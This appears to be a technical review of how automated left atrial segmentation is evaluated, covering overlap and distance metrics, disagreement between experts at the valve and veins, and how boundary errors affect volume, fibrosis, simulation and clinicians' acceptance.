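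With the Hausdorff distance, δ = 10 − 6.7 = 3.3 mm, which does count against the model. But this result depends on how closely the experts agree at the valve. If their planes were 7.1 mm apart instead of 5 mm, the mean distance between experts would be about 9.5 mm, which is the average in the atrial reproducibility study, and δ would fall to 0.5 mm. If the planes were 10 mm apart, δ would be negative.

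The result therefore depends on who is on the panel. The test treats the experts as fixed, so its result applies only to them. Hu's team warns against choosing experts who are likely to draw nearly identical outlines, such as colleagues with the same training, because that would demand an unrealistic level of agreement. For the atrium, experts could also agree too little if their hospitals have different rules for where to cut off the veins, which would make it easier for a poor model to pass.

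A small test set also makes it easier to pass. The published interval for the lung nodules implies that δ had a standard deviation of about 0.08 between images. With that spread and 20 scans, the interval would extend about 0.035 on either side of the estimate, so a model whose mean Dice was 0.03 below the experts' would pass. Atrial scores usually vary less, but many atrial test sets have 20 scans or fewer.

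Applying the test to each region separately would solve much of the problem. In the example, the experts drew the vein that the model missed identically, so their dissimilarity for that vein is 0 and the model's is 1. This gives δ = 1, the largest possible value, however much the experts disagree about the valve.

### Agreeing on the cuts beforehand

Experts can avoid some of the disagreement by settling on a rule before they draw anything. *Left atrial anatomy and atrial arrhythmia recurrence after pulsed-field ablation* puts each vein's ostium at the inflection point between the atrial wall and the vein wall. It counts two left veins as having a common ostium only if the shared trunk runs at least 10 mm before dividing. Two readers might still place the inflection point slightly differently, but they have no reason to disagree about how to classify a 5 mm trunk.

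Written rules don't always produce close agreement, though. Stockinger, Karle and colleagues (2021), in *Heart atlas for retrospective cardiac dosimetry*, gave six observers illustrated instructions for outlining the heart and several of its parts on CT scans from 16 patients. The observers had used the atlas before but had no shared training on it. Their average agreement was:

| Structure | Dice | Average surface distance | Hausdorff distance |
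|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heart | 0.94 | 2.0 mm | 12.7 mm |
| Aortic valve region | 0.57 | 4.2 mm | 10.8 mm |
| Pulmonary valve region | 0.40 | 5.7 mm | 12.7 mm |

Stockinger's team thinks the valve regions varied because the instructions started from a coronary artery that was often hard to see. The scans had no contrast agent, and some had slices 10 mm thick, so the conditions were worse than in a typical ablation scan. The operators in the atrial reproducibility study also had a written procedure, but it let them choose the size and position of the cutting sphere.

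The reproducibility study proposes keeping the network's valve label in every case, so that users no longer place the valve cut by hand. This would make the cuts more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. Clipping both masks at the same plane before scoring, as the 2013 challenge did, removes some differences in convention but hides leaks through the valve.

Developers can also score where a model places the valve plane. *Atri-U*, a program for measuring the left atrium on cardiac MRI, marks the two hinge points of the mitral valve, where the leaflets attach, on two-dimensional views. Its points were typically 1 to 2.5 pixels from the radiologists', and the angle of its valve line differed from theirs by about as much as theirs differed from one another. The program's median Dice for the atrium, 0.94 to 0.96, does not measure the valve plane directly.

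### How much disagreement to allow

Measured disagreement between experts can also be used to set the tolerance for testing a model. *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT within 16-hours* limited how much worse a model's agreement with experts could be than the experts' agreement with each other. The model's HD95 could be at most 3 mm larger, and its volume difference at most 3 mL larger. This is stricter than only checking for a significant difference, because a model can't pass just because the test was too small to detect one.

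The limits still have to suit the organ. For metrics that run from 0 to 1, the stroke study allowed a shortfall of 0.20. The experts in Feng's study agreed with each other with a median Dice of 0.944, so an atrial model could pass with a Dice below 0.75 under the same limit.

For the atrium, it would make sense to set separate tolerances for the wall, the valve plane and each ostium, based on how far trained experts differ at each. Normalised surface distance allows this if the program applies a different tolerance to each region. Disagreement among experts at the valve would then no longer loosen the standard for the wall.

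The tolerance should be based on typical disagreement, not the worst case. Two operators in the reproducibility study differed by nearly 30 mm, and almost any valve plane would fall within a tolerance that wide. Even typical disagreement shows only how precisely people can place a cut, not whether an error of the same size is harmless to the patient.

### A moved cut and a missing vein

Protocols keep different lengths of vein, which can explain why a vein in a mask is too long or too short. But each protocol applies its rule to every vein, so a difference in protocol doesn't explain a mask that leaves out one of the four main veins. The operators in the reproducibility study treated missing veins as errors. They switched to the manual procedure to correct 49 of the 100 cases, mainly because the network had mislabelled, joined or missed veins.

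An evaluation can separate the two kinds of error by checking whether the model found each vein and then, for the veins it found, measuring how far its cut is from the expert's along the vein. It could then report, for example, "four of four veins found, one cut 10 mm too far out."

Small extra veins need more care, because experts may not agree that they are there. In *An analysis of the left top pulmonary vein*, a CT study, agreement on the presence of a small additional vein was excellent on the right side (kappa = 0.86) but only moderate on the left (kappa = 0.43). Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

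Some of these disagreements may be oversights. In *When Experts Disagree*, Geshvadi, So and colleagues (2025) asked 11 raters whether circled regions in X-ray images of the brain's blood supply contained a vessel. The raters said yes 90% of the time where two annotators had both marked one, and about 80% of the time where only one had. But they said yes fairly readily, including for over a third of the regions neither annotator had marked.

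Protocols can also exclude extra veins deliberately. The software in the atrial reproducibility study assumes four pulmonary veins in one step and includes tools for ignoring smaller ones. A protocol should therefore state the smallest vein that counts, and the experts should agree on which veins are present before anyone scores the model. Missing a vein that the experts dispute is weak evidence against the model, but missing one that they all marked is an error under any convention about where to cut.

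## What do valve and vein errors do to measurements and treatment?

A missing vein is an error under any protocol, but how much it matters to the patient depends on what the mask is used for. It may barely change an estimate of atrial volume, yet leave a cardiologist without the diameter of a vein that needs treatment. A recent CT study took volume and vein measurements from the same masks and found much better agreement on volume.

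### Eight measurements from one mask

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Automated three-dimensional left atrial analysis on computed tomography angiography*, used scans of 407 patients from one hospital in Hangzhou, China. They trained a network on 270 patients, validated it on 87 and kept 50 for a final evaluation. The network outlines the atrium, the appendage and the pulmonary veins, and a geometry program calculates eight kinds of measurement from the masks. The program takes a vein's ostium to be the smallest cross-section within 5 mm of the junction that touches both the vein and the atrium. Fan's team ran the same program on the experts' masks, so any difference in the measurements comes from the masks.

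In the validation group, the mean Dice was 0.984 for the atrium, 0.950 for the veins and 0.944 for the appendage. But the atrium's HD95 was 6.5 mm, more than twice the 2.7 mm that Gunawardhana's model reached at Utah with a lower Dice of 0.923. Although the scans and probably the software were different, a Dice of 0.984 doesn't guarantee small boundary errors.

The measurements agreed with the experts' to varying degrees in the 50 evaluation patients. The last column gives the limits of agreement, the range expected to contain 95% of the differences between model and expert:

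| Measurement | ICC | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial volume | 0.99 | −10.3 to 9.4 mL |
| Atrial diameters (three directions) | 0.97–0.99 | About 6 mm either way |
| Vein ostium diameters | 0.83–0.90 | About 3 mm either way |
| Angles between neighbouring veins | 0.82–0.84 | About 14° either way |
| Appendage volume | 0.92 | −11.9 to 8.4 mL |
| Appendage ostium diameter | 0.94 | −0.9 to 2.2 mm |

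(The volume ICC is 0.999 in the paper's text and 0.99 in its table.)

Two specialists then graded each patient's results. Grade A meant that the atrial, vein and appendage measurements were all usable without edits. In the validation group, 55 of 87 patients (63%) received grade A. For the evaluation group, the paper's text gives 38 of 50 (76%), but its table gives 37 (74%). The table is probably right, because the paper's failure analysis counts 13 patients in that group with lower grades.

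Segmentations for 45 of the 137 patients needed some correction. Fan and colleagues traced 16 of these cases to a misplaced plane between the atrium and a vein, 15 to unusual vein anatomy, such as two veins with a common trunk, and 14 to the appendage. The veins were therefore involved in 31 of the 45 failures, or nearly a quarter of all patients graded. A developer who saw only the veins' Dice of 0.950 would have had little reason to expect so many vein failures.

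The model took half a minute per patient, compared with 15 minutes by hand, but the half minute doesn't appear to include the time needed to correct the failures.

### Atrial volume

A high ICC for volume is weak evidence that the valve plane is in the right place. For two methods, the ICC is approximately:

ICC = V / (V + E + b²/2)

Here V is the variance in volume between patients, E is the variance of each method's random error, and b is the average difference between the methods. The differences between Fan's model and the experts had a standard deviation of 4.9 mL. Each difference contains the random error of both methods, so E is half of 4.9², or about 12.

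V depends on how much atrial volume varies between patients. Corrado, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying atrial anatomy uncertainty from clinical data*, report standard deviations of 27 to 33 mL in two groups of patients. A standard deviation of 30 mL gives a V of 900. With no average difference, the ICC is 900 / 912, or 0.99, which matches the figure in Fan's table. An ICC of 0.999 would require a standard deviation of about 110 mL.

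If the model also puts the valve plane 5 mm too far into the atrium in every patient, losing 5 mL each time, the ICC falls only to 900 / (900 + 12 + 12.5), or 0.97, which most readers would still call excellent. A 5 mL loss is also well within Fan's limits of agreement, as is the 7.1 mL lost when a model leaves out all four vein stubs of the example atrium.

Losing 5 mL makes no difference for many patients, because a 160 mL atrium is enlarged with or without it, but it can change the classification of an atrium near the cut-off. Fan's team counted atria above 116 mL as enlarged, which applied to about a third of their patients. If volumes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 mL, underestimating every volume by 5 mL would move about 6% of all patients from "enlarged" to "normal". A model that made only this error would have a Dice of about 0.98 on a 116 mL atrium.

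### Emptying fraction

Cardiologists also measure how much of its blood the atrium empties with each heartbeat. The emptying fraction is the largest volume minus the smallest, divided by the largest. It requires masks at two moments, so the effect of a valve error depends on whether the model repeats it. For an atrium that shrinks from 100 mL to 60 mL, the results are:

| Valve error | Largest volume | Smallest volume | Emptying fraction |
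|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 mL | 60 mL | 40% |
| 5 mL missing at both moments | 95 mL | 55 mL | 42% |
| 5 mL missing only when fullest | 95 mL | 60 mL | 37% |
| 5 mL missing only when emptiest | 100 mL | 55 mL | 45% |

An error mostly cancels out if the model repeats it at both moments. If the error occurs at only one, it has a larger effect, and whether it raises or lowers the measurement depends on which moment it affects. Since the valve ring moves as the heart beats, a model could easily place the valve plane well at one moment and badly at the other.

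### What the slice next to the valve does in the ventricles

The mitral valve plane is also the upper limit of the left ventricle, and models have similar trouble there. Cardiologists usually measure the ventricles on a stack of MRI slices, and the slice closest to the valves is called the basal slice. Two research teams have examined how errors in that slice affect ventricular measurements.

Bourfiss, Sander and colleagues (2022), in *Towards automatic classification of cardiovascular magnetic resonance Task Force Criteria*, studied people suspected of having arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that weakens the right ventricle and can cause life-threatening arrhythmias. Doctors diagnose it with a points system. An MRI scan adds points if the ventricle's wall moves abnormally and either its volume or its ejection fraction (the share of its blood it pumps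 out per beat) crosses a fixed cut-off.

The team tested a network on 157 people. On average, 31% of its wrongly labelled right ventricular voxels were in the basal slice, although each scan had 12 to 18 slices. The researchers then replaced that one slice with the expert's version, left the rest of the mask alone, and repeated the measurements:

| Right ventricle | Network alone | Basal slice replaced |
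|---|---|---|
| Dice when fullest | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Dice when emptiest | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Hausdorff distance when fullest | 10.4 mm | 9.2 mm |
| Volume error when fullest (mean ± standard deviation) | −9.9 ± 13.9 mL | −5.5 ± 9.6 mL |
| MRI criteria classified correctly | 149 of 157 | 156 of 157 |

Correcting one slice removed seven of the eight misclassifications, while Dice rose by only 0.02 to 0.03. The remaining error involved a woman whose ventricle measured 102 mL per square metre of body surface by hand and 97 mL automatically. The automatic value fell below the cut-off of 100, so she lost one point, but her diagnosis did not change.

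The 95% accuracy probably overstates how well the network performs alone, because a radiologist judged wall motion by eye in every version of the test, and a volume error could change the result only when motion was abnormal. On the other hand, the replacement slice came from the same reference that the team used for scoring, so a different expert's correction would probably have helped less.

Hadler, Ammann and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results in *A comparison of vendor artificial intelligence solutions for automated post-processing*, which tested two commercial programs and a Siemens research application on 346 heart scans. All three segmented the middle of the left ventricle well, with a Dice of 0.93 to 0.94. But at the base, the Siemens application missed the expert's last left ventricular slice in 40.5% of cases, and cvi42, one of the commercial programs, added a slice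 beyond the expert's last one in 24% of right ventricles.

Even so, every average volume and ejection fraction stayed within limits based on the variation between human readers. The Siemens application underestimated the volume of the left ventricle by 7.8 mL when full and 6.4 mL when empty. These errors partly cancelled, so its ejection fraction was only 2.1 percentage points too high. Across all three programs, fewer than three slices per patient needed correction on average.

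Hadler and colleagues got worse results in smaller groups. In 30 patients with thickened left ventricles, the Siemens application underestimated the full volume by 12.5 mL, which was outside the limit. The comparison also left out four scans on which programs had skipped several slices or returned nothing usable.

The millilitre values in these results don't apply to the atrium. The ventricular slices were 7 to 10 mm thick, so one wrong slice displaces the boundary by that much, whereas atrial scans are usually much finer. The two studies are consistent with each other, though, because errors beside the valve may be tolerable in a group's average and still change the classification of a patient close to a cut-off.

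### Vein size and ablation planning

The limits of agreement for vein diameters in Fan's study were about ±3 mm, a fifth of the width of a 15 mm vein. Fan's team describes the limits for vein diameters and angles as less than 10% of the mean. That can't be right for the diameters, because the mean ostium would have to be over 30 mm wide, about twice the typical size.

The experts didn't agree perfectly either. In 20 pilot cases, the ICC between two radiologists was 0.89 to 0.92 for vein diameters, only slightly better than the 0.83 to 0.90 between the model and the experts. The model's ICC was 0.79 for patients with common trunks and 0.86 for those with typical veins.

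A misplaced cut changes the measured diameter because many veins widen towards the atrium. Suppose a vein widens from 15 mm to 20 mm over its last 10 mm. Its diameter then changes by 0.5 mm per millimetre of length, so a cut 6 mm out of place gives a diameter 3 mm too large or too small. Fan's geometry program can't fully correct for this because it searches for the ostium only near the junction marked by the masks.

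If the model misses a vein entirely, its segmentation gives no diameter for that vein. Unless the developer counts the missed vein as a failure, it drops out of the comparison, as an empty mask can drop out of a mean Dice score.

Vein diameter influences the choice of catheter, and the angles between veins affect how easily a catheter can reach them. Fan's team showed that vein measurements are less reliable than volume, but did not test whether the model's errors would have led a cardiologist to choose a different catheter or burn in a different place.

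### Fibrosis in a thin wall

The atrial wall is only 0.5 to 3 mm thick, according to *Personalized computational modeling of left atrial geometry and transmural myofiber architecture* (2018), so a small boundary error could make the software measure blood or a neighbouring organ instead of the wall.

Most programs allow for some error. The one Razeghi and colleagues used draws a short line through each point on the mask's surface, from 1 mm inside to 3 mm outside, and keeps the brightest value along it. If the wall is 2 mm thick, the line still crosses all of it when the surface is up to 1 mm too far in or out. When the surface is 3 mm out of place in either direction, the line misses the wall completely. Gunawardhana's model had an average cavity error of 0.7 mm at Utah, within the 1 mm margin, but 2.0 mm at Waikato, twice that margin.

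If the line extends too far out, it may include bright tissue outside the atrium. *Impaired left atrial reservoir and conduit strain in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2021) warns that the aorta, which runs close behind the atrium, can distort the result there. *AtrialJSQnet* made some of its scar errors where the left atrium meets the right.

Razeghi's team notes that the regions at the valve and the veins contain more fibrotic tissue than the body of the atrium, so protocols usually remove them. *Left atrial function and fibrosis in lifelong endurance athletes* (2025), for example, ignores bright tissue at the valve ring. If a model puts the cut at the valve or a vein too far out, the software counts tissue that the protocol excludes.

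Suppose the body of an atrium has 80 cm² of wall, of which 14.4 cm² (18%) is fibrotic. The model wrongly includes one vein stub with a side wall of 4.7 cm², all of it bright. The fibrosis score rises to (14.4 + 4.7) / (80 + 4.7), or 22.5%. In the grading scheme that Li and colleagues reproduce, this moves the patient from mild fibrosis (5–20%) to moderate fibrosis (20–35%). After treatment, 28% of patients with mild fibrosis had a recurrence, compared with 35% of those with moderate fibrosis. If only half the stub were bright, the score would be 19.8% and the grade would stay the same.

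Disagreement about where to cut the veins and valve seems to affect total fibrosis scores fairly little. The clinicians in Razeghi's study agreed poorly on the veins and the valve, but the ICC between their fibrosis scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the brightness threshold. The network's scores agreed with the manual ones at least as closely. Varying the software's search distance for the wall from 1 to 6 mm made no statistically significant difference, although the result was close to significance (P = 0.06).

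This is the best evidence here against the view that a poor vein boundary makes a mask useless, but it has two weaknesses. The highest ICC, 0.99, came from a threshold so strict that most fibrosis scores were near zero, which makes agreement easy. The score is also a single percentage for the whole atrium, so it doesn't show whether the fibrosis is in the right place.

Even with a perfect atrial mask, a fibrosis measurement would still depend on the brightness threshold and the assumed wall thickness. The threshold may matter more than the atrial boundary. Researchers commonly divide each voxel's brightness by the average brightness of the blood and count the tissue as fibrotic if the result exceeds a chosen ratio. *Atrial fibrosis in atrial fibrillation*, a 2025 review, found no consensus on that ratio and lists proposals from about 1.2 to 1.61. The assumed wall thickness can add further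 error. *Right atrial function and fibrosis in relation to successful atrial fibrillation ablation* (2022) assumed a wall two pixels thick throughout and acknowledges that the real wall varies in thickness.

### Closing the appendage

Fan's model measured the appendage's ostium more consistently than the openings of the veins. Its differences from the experts' measurements had a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, about half that for the veins. The average difference, 0.64 mm, was statistically significant and appeared in both test groups. A developer could correct a constant difference like this, but only after measuring it.

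Appendage volume was less reliable. The limits of agreement allow an error of 10 mL, which is as large as the whole appendage in the example where a model missed it. The limits for atrial volume were about as wide in millilitres, but the atrium is many times larger.

Even an accurate diameter may not be enough to choose an implant. Fan's program reports the diameter of a circle with the same area as the ostium, but most ostia are oval. A 20 × 30 mm oval has an equivalent diameter of 24.5 mm, 5.5 mm less than its longer diameter. A circular ostium 24.5 mm across would get the same number. Fan's team plans to add a measure of how oval the ostium is, and says the program's accuracy for device sizing still needs a prospective test.

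### Simulated rhythm and flow

Simulations allow a more direct experiment because researchers can move the boundary on purpose and rerun the model. Corrado's team did this in 2020 with a statistical model of atrial shape built from scans of 70 patients. For each of three other patients, they generated 12,000 slightly different atria compatible with the scan and calculated how long an electrical signal would take to reach each point of the wall.

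The measured shapes typically differed from the statistical model's best estimate by about 2.3 mm in each direction. The resulting arrival times had a standard deviation of at most about 8 ms, or roughly 5% of the time the signal takes to cross the atrium. For this use, uncertainty of a few millimetres had a modest effect. But the researchers had removed the veins, the appendage and the valve before they built the model, so the experiment tested the effect of uncertainty in the shape of the atrial body, not the effect of a missing vein.

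Arrhythmia predictions are more sensitive to errors in atrial shape. Corrado, Roney and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of shape uncertainty on predicted arrhythmias*, simulated ten patients' atria before and after ablation and sorted the results into 34 possible outcomes. They compared a single model of each patient with a range of models that allowed for uncertainty in shape and fibrosis. In eight of the ten patients, the single model did not predict the most likely outcome.

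The team also varied the shape and the fibrosis separately. When only the shape varied, the share of simulations in which the signal circled a large loop rose from about 54% to 68%, and the share driven by diseased tissue fell from 33% to 18%. When only the fibrosis varied, arrhythmias that stopped by themselves fell from about 14% to 7%. The shape mainly affected predictions of the large loops, which is plausible because these loops run around the chamber's openings and other obstacles. All these comparisons were between simulations, so they show that the prediction is unstable but don't show whether it was wrong about the patient.

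Some changes to the veins have little effect. *Pro-arrhythmogenic effects of atrial fibrillation-induced electrical remodelling* (2013) tested a computer model of the atria with shorter sleeves of vein tissue. The period in which an extra beat could start a circling signal changed by less than 3 ms. The study used one anatomy and did not test removing a vein.

Fewer studies have examined the valve plane. In the ventricles, *Segmentation Uncertainty Quantification in Cardiac Propagation Models* (2022) used 15 segmentations of the same person and found that the predicted uncertainty was concentrated near the base of the heart, where the valves are. *Assessing the importance of sex and disease-specific anatomy* (2026) built models of all four chambers and suggested that valve planes and vessel junctions may amplify segmentation errors, but it did not measure the effect.

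Simulations of blood flow depend on small details of the appendage's shape, which affect the estimated risk of stroke. *Effect of Wall Motion Sampling on CFD‐Derived Left Atrial Flow Metrics* (2026) modelled five atria from MRI and acknowledges that the masks made the appendage smoother than CT would have. A mask that is accurate enough to measure volume can therefore be too smooth for these simulations.

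### Checks before and during treatment

A cardiologist can correct the model's mask. In Fan's study, most patients with a lower grade needed only local changes to the vein ostia. Bourfiss's team estimates that correcting just the basal slice would take about 2 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for outlining both ventricles by hand. But someone has to notice the error first, which is easier when they know where to look.

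Li and colleagues list X-ray imaging and intracardiac ultrasound as other ways to see the atrium and veins during an ablation. Cardiologists can also use a catheter to record the chamber's shape and electrical activity (electroanatomical mapping) and align the earlier scan with that map. A large vein missing from the mask would probably become obvious at this point.

A small missed vein might not show up on the live images. Li's team notes that intracardiac ultrasound has trouble detecting small branches close to the ostium, and a model is also most likely to miss these veins. Corrado's team adds that electroanatomical maps are noisy and have limited resolution. The live images reduce the risk from a bad mask, but they aren't a perfect reference.

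They also come too late for some decisions. If a doctor uses a fibrosis score to decide who should have an ablation, a patient wrongly graded as unsuitable never reaches the procedure where someone might notice the error. The same applies to an atrial volume just below a cut-off. For these uses, the only safeguard is to check the mask or measurement beforehand.

The studies discussed here link segmentation errors at the valve or a vein to changed measurements, classifications and simulated arrhythmias, but none shows that such an error changed a patient's outcome. Razeghi's team compared automatic fibrosis scores with the return of arrhythmia in 89 patients, but that tests whether fibrosis predicts recurrence, not whether a misplaced boundary caused a worse result. Fan's team states that it has not demonstrated any effect on ablation success, and that its grades reflect expert opinion rather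 than thresholds tested against outcomes.

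## Does a high Dice predict that clinicians will accept the result?

In Fan's study, specialists judged the results usable without edits for only 63% of the validation patients, although the mean Dice for the atrium was 0.984. Without outcome data, such judgements are often the best test a developer has of whether a mask is good enough to use. If Dice predicted them reliably, doctors would have little need to review the masks. Studies of other organs and of tumours suggest that Dice predicts them fairly well when the masks range from useless to excellent, but poorly when most of the masks are good.

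### The Illinois heart study

In *Quantifying Relation Between Mean Validation Dice Similarity Coefficient and Clinical Utility*, a University of Illinois study, Jockisch, Davey and colleagues had a cardiologist review 402 automated CT segmentations of the heart muscle. The models had a mean Dice of about 90% in validation, but the cardiologist judged 52.7% of the segmentations clinically accurate.

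The team used a binomial test to calculate how likely a result of 52.7% would be if the true share of accurate masks were 90%, and found a probability below one in a thousand. But a mean Dice of 0.90 gave them no reason to expect 90%, because it measures overlap, not the share of masks that a doctor would accept. If every mask scored exactly 0.90, a doctor who needed 0.85 would accept all of them and one who needed 0.95 would accept none.

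The team hypothesized that Dice does not correlate with clinical utility. Testing this would require a Dice score for each of the 402 masks, to see whether the rejected ones scored lower.

The result is still useful because a cardiologist rejected about 190 masks from models whose average score many papers would present as a success. The sample puts this reviewer's acceptance rate between about 48% and 58% with 95% confidence. Another cardiologist might have been stricter or more lenient. If the 402 scans were harder than the validation scans, that would have lowered the acceptance rate.

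### Acceptance at different levels of Dice

In other studies, acceptance rates don't rise with mean Dice. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), 17 radiation oncologists worked on 305 test cases with and without a model's help. The model's mean IoU was 0.92, which corresponds to a Dice of about 0.96, but the most experienced group still edited about a third of the model's outlines.

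*Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (Church, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines tumours and other lesions on CT, guided by the arrows and measuring lines that radiologists leave on scans. Its mean Dice on public test data was only 0.65 with arrows and 0.76 with lines. Yet two radiologists who scored its masks on 60 scans from a hospital archive judged that 62% needed no changes and 25% needed only minor ones.

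*From Vision to Context* (Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of models that outline radiotherapy targets with the help of a prompt, such as a mouse click or a patient's clinical notes. In one study, the outlines had a mean Dice of 0.80, and eight radiation oncologists found more than 97% of them acceptable.

| Study | Structure | Mean Dice | Clinicians' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
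| Church and colleagues | Lesions, CT | 0.65–0.76 | 62% needed no changes |
| One study in Kombat's review | Target for throat cancer, CT | 0.80 | Over 97% acceptable |
| Jockisch and colleagues | Heart muscle, CT | About 0.90 | 52.7% clinically accurate |
| *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory* | Chest tumours and organs | About 0.96 | Experts left 65.7% unedited |
| Fan and colleagues | Left atrium, CT | 0.984 | 63% usable without edits |

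These rates aren't directly comparable, because "acceptable" is a lower standard than "unedited", Fan's grades also covered the veins and the appendage, and Church's team measured Dice and acceptance on different scans. The table shows that a developer can't infer an acceptance rate from a Dice score, but given these differences, it doesn't show that a high Dice makes acceptance less likely.

Developers often don't ask clinicians to judge the outlines. All 13 studies in Kombat's review reported Dice and 12 reported HD95, but only six had a radiation oncologist evaluate the outlines. None reported sensitivity or precision, which would have shown whether a model tended to miss tumour or include healthy tissue.

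### Ratings compared case by case

A better test is to collect a Dice score and a rating for the same masks. In an experiment on brain tumours published in 2023, eight specialists at three American academic centres rated a model's outlines for 60 cases from 1 (not acceptable) to 4 (acceptable without changes). Four specialists rated each case. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of cases in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau between Dice and the mean rating was 0.23. Ignoring ties, Dice and the mean rating put about 62% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The Hausdorff distance agreed better with the ratings, with a tau of 0.51, or about 76% of pairs.

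The tumours in that experiment were hard to outline because they had blurred edges and had already been operated on. The model's mean Dice was 0.72, while the mean Dice between two experts' outlines was only 0.64. A specialist could reasonably have preferred the model's outline to the reference, even where the differences between them lowered the model's Dice.

*The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation* found no stronger link between Dice and acceptance for the heart, even though the heart has clearer edges. It compared an off-the-shelf model with one trained on the hospital's own data. In a blind test, evaluators checked each result against 17 items. They accepted significantly more results from the locally trained model, but across cases, that model's Dice did not rise with its acceptance rate. Average surface distance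 and HD95 showed no consistent trend either.

Surgeons' ratings followed Dice much more closely in *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?* (de Jong, Li and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 26 surgeons rated 46 overlays on 12 video clips of robot-assisted operations to remove the oesophagus. Two models had produced the overlays, which coloured in structures such as the airways, nerves and aorta. The researchers scored the overlays against reference outlines they had prepared for all 8,326 frames. Overlap metrics, including Dice, were among those that correlated most strongly with the surgeons' accuracy ratings, ahead of the distance metrics. Among the most experienced surgeons, surface Dice and Boundary IoU also correlated well.

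A study of children's brain tumours also found that ratings followed Dice. Piffer, Buchner and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing efficiency in paediatric brain tumour segmentation*, tested a model on 53 patients and had two experts rate each part of the tumour from 1 to 4 stars. The team also timed how long it took to correct the masks compared with drawing them by hand:

| Part of the tumour | Mean Dice | Mean ratings (two experts) | Time saved |
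|---|---|---|---|
| Region bright on T2 scans, usually the whole tumour | 0.85 | 3.50 and 3.58 | 83% |
| Part that brightens with contrast | 0.75 | 3.14 and 3.12 | 42% |
| Fluid-filled cysts | 0.26 | 1.94 and 2.00 | 27% |

The parts rank in the same order on all three measures. One rater had also helped correct the reference masks and might therefore have favoured outlines close to them, but the other rater's scores were nearly identical. Because the table compares averages for three very different structures, it doesn't show whether Dice could identify the unusable masks within any one of them.

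### Why Dice works in some studies and not others

The range of mask quality explains much of the difference. Piffer's masks ranged from nearly useless to nearly perfect, and any sensible metric would separate those. De Jong's team found the strongest correlations for the airways and nerves, where quality varied, and weaker ones for structures such as the aorta, which the models nearly always outlined well.

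A standard formula shows how large this effect can be. If Dice and the ratings have a correlation of r across a wide range of masks, and we keep only a group whose Dice scores have a standard deviation k times as large, the correlation becomes:

r′ = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

If Dice and quality have a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.32 when the spread of Dice scores shrinks to a quarter of its original size. The underlying relationship would be unchanged, but Dice would be much less useful for choosing between the remaining masks. Atrial models are usually in this position, because most of their scores lie within a few hundredths of each other.

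Structure size also matters when a study pools several organs. In de Jong's videos, the azygos vein sometimes appeared small and at the edge of the picture, and surgeons rated its overlay highly although its metrics were low. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, which tested a commercial program on 120 cases, found low Dice scores but clinically acceptable surface distances for the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross. A single Dice threshold for all organs would reject many good masks of small structures and pass some poor masks of large ones.

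The third factor is how the clinician will use the mask. Church's radiologists judged whether a mask was good enough for clinical measurements, which include a lesion's longest diameter. That diameter depends mainly on the two ends of the lesion, so a mask with a mediocre Dice can still give a usable measurement. On the team's main test set, the model's average error in this diameter was 11.1%.

The same thing could happen with the 100 mL example atrium, where the mask missing one vein stub has a higher Dice than the mask drawn 1 mm too far in. A cardiologist measuring volume would probably prefer the mask with the missing vein, because it loses far less volume. A cardiologist planning an ablation around the veins would almost certainly prefer the other mask, so the Dice ranking would match only the first cardiologist's preference.

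A local score may follow clinicians' ratings more closely than an aggregate one. A team from Leeds describes a version of Dice that compares outlines region by region and maps the errors, and reports that it correlates well with those ratings (*Abstract Book PART II*, 2026, from the annual meeting of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society).

### Editing time

The time a doctor spends correcting a mask is a more direct measure of the work it creates than a rating, which is an opinion. Dice predicts this time imperfectly because the doctor has to redraw the wrong parts of the outline, however much of the volume inside is correct.

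*Auto-segmentation for total marrow irradiation* compared 467 outlines from 21 patients with the clinical versions. Staff estimated that complete contouring took 4–8 hours by hand and 1–3 hours with the model. The researchers used the share of each structure's surface that was within 1 mm of the final outline as a proxy for the work saved. This share had a correlation of 0.76 with Dice, which the paper describes as "not well correlated". That seems too harsh, since Dice accounts for about 58% of the variation. But the stomach, rectum and bowel were important exceptions. Their average Dice was above 0.9, yet less than 70% of their surface was within 1 mm, so a doctor working to that standard would have to redraw more than 30% of the outline.

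Added path length, the length of outline an editor has to draw to correct the mask, measures this work more directly. If a valve plane is out of place, for example, the added path length includes the whole line across the valve on every affected slice, even if the volume between the original and corrected lines is small.

The type of structure also affects editing time. In *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems*, corrections took from 0 seconds for the lens of the eye to 206 seconds for the bowels. Correcting the bowels took about as long as drawing them by hand, although the programs saved 64–99% of the time overall.

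Only two of the 13 studies in Kombat's review measured contouring time. One reported a median Dice of 0.79 and a 72% reduction in time, and the other reported a Dice of 0.93 and an 82% reduction. The time reductions are closer than the Dice scores would suggest, but the studies involved different tumours and workflows.

### Radiation dose

In radiotherapy, researchers can test the consequences of a bad outline without waiting for patient outcomes. Planning software uses the outlines to aim radiation at the tumour and spare nearby organs, so researchers can change an outline, make a new plan and calculate how the dose changes.

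*The predictive value of segmentation metrics on dosimetry in organs at risk* (Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues, 2021) studied 12 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For eight organs in each patient, the team prepared five alternative outlines, for a total of 480. Of each five, two came from other doctors, one from a neural network and two from deliberate changes to the reference outline. The team made a new treatment plan for each set of outlines and measured how much radiation the true organs would receive.

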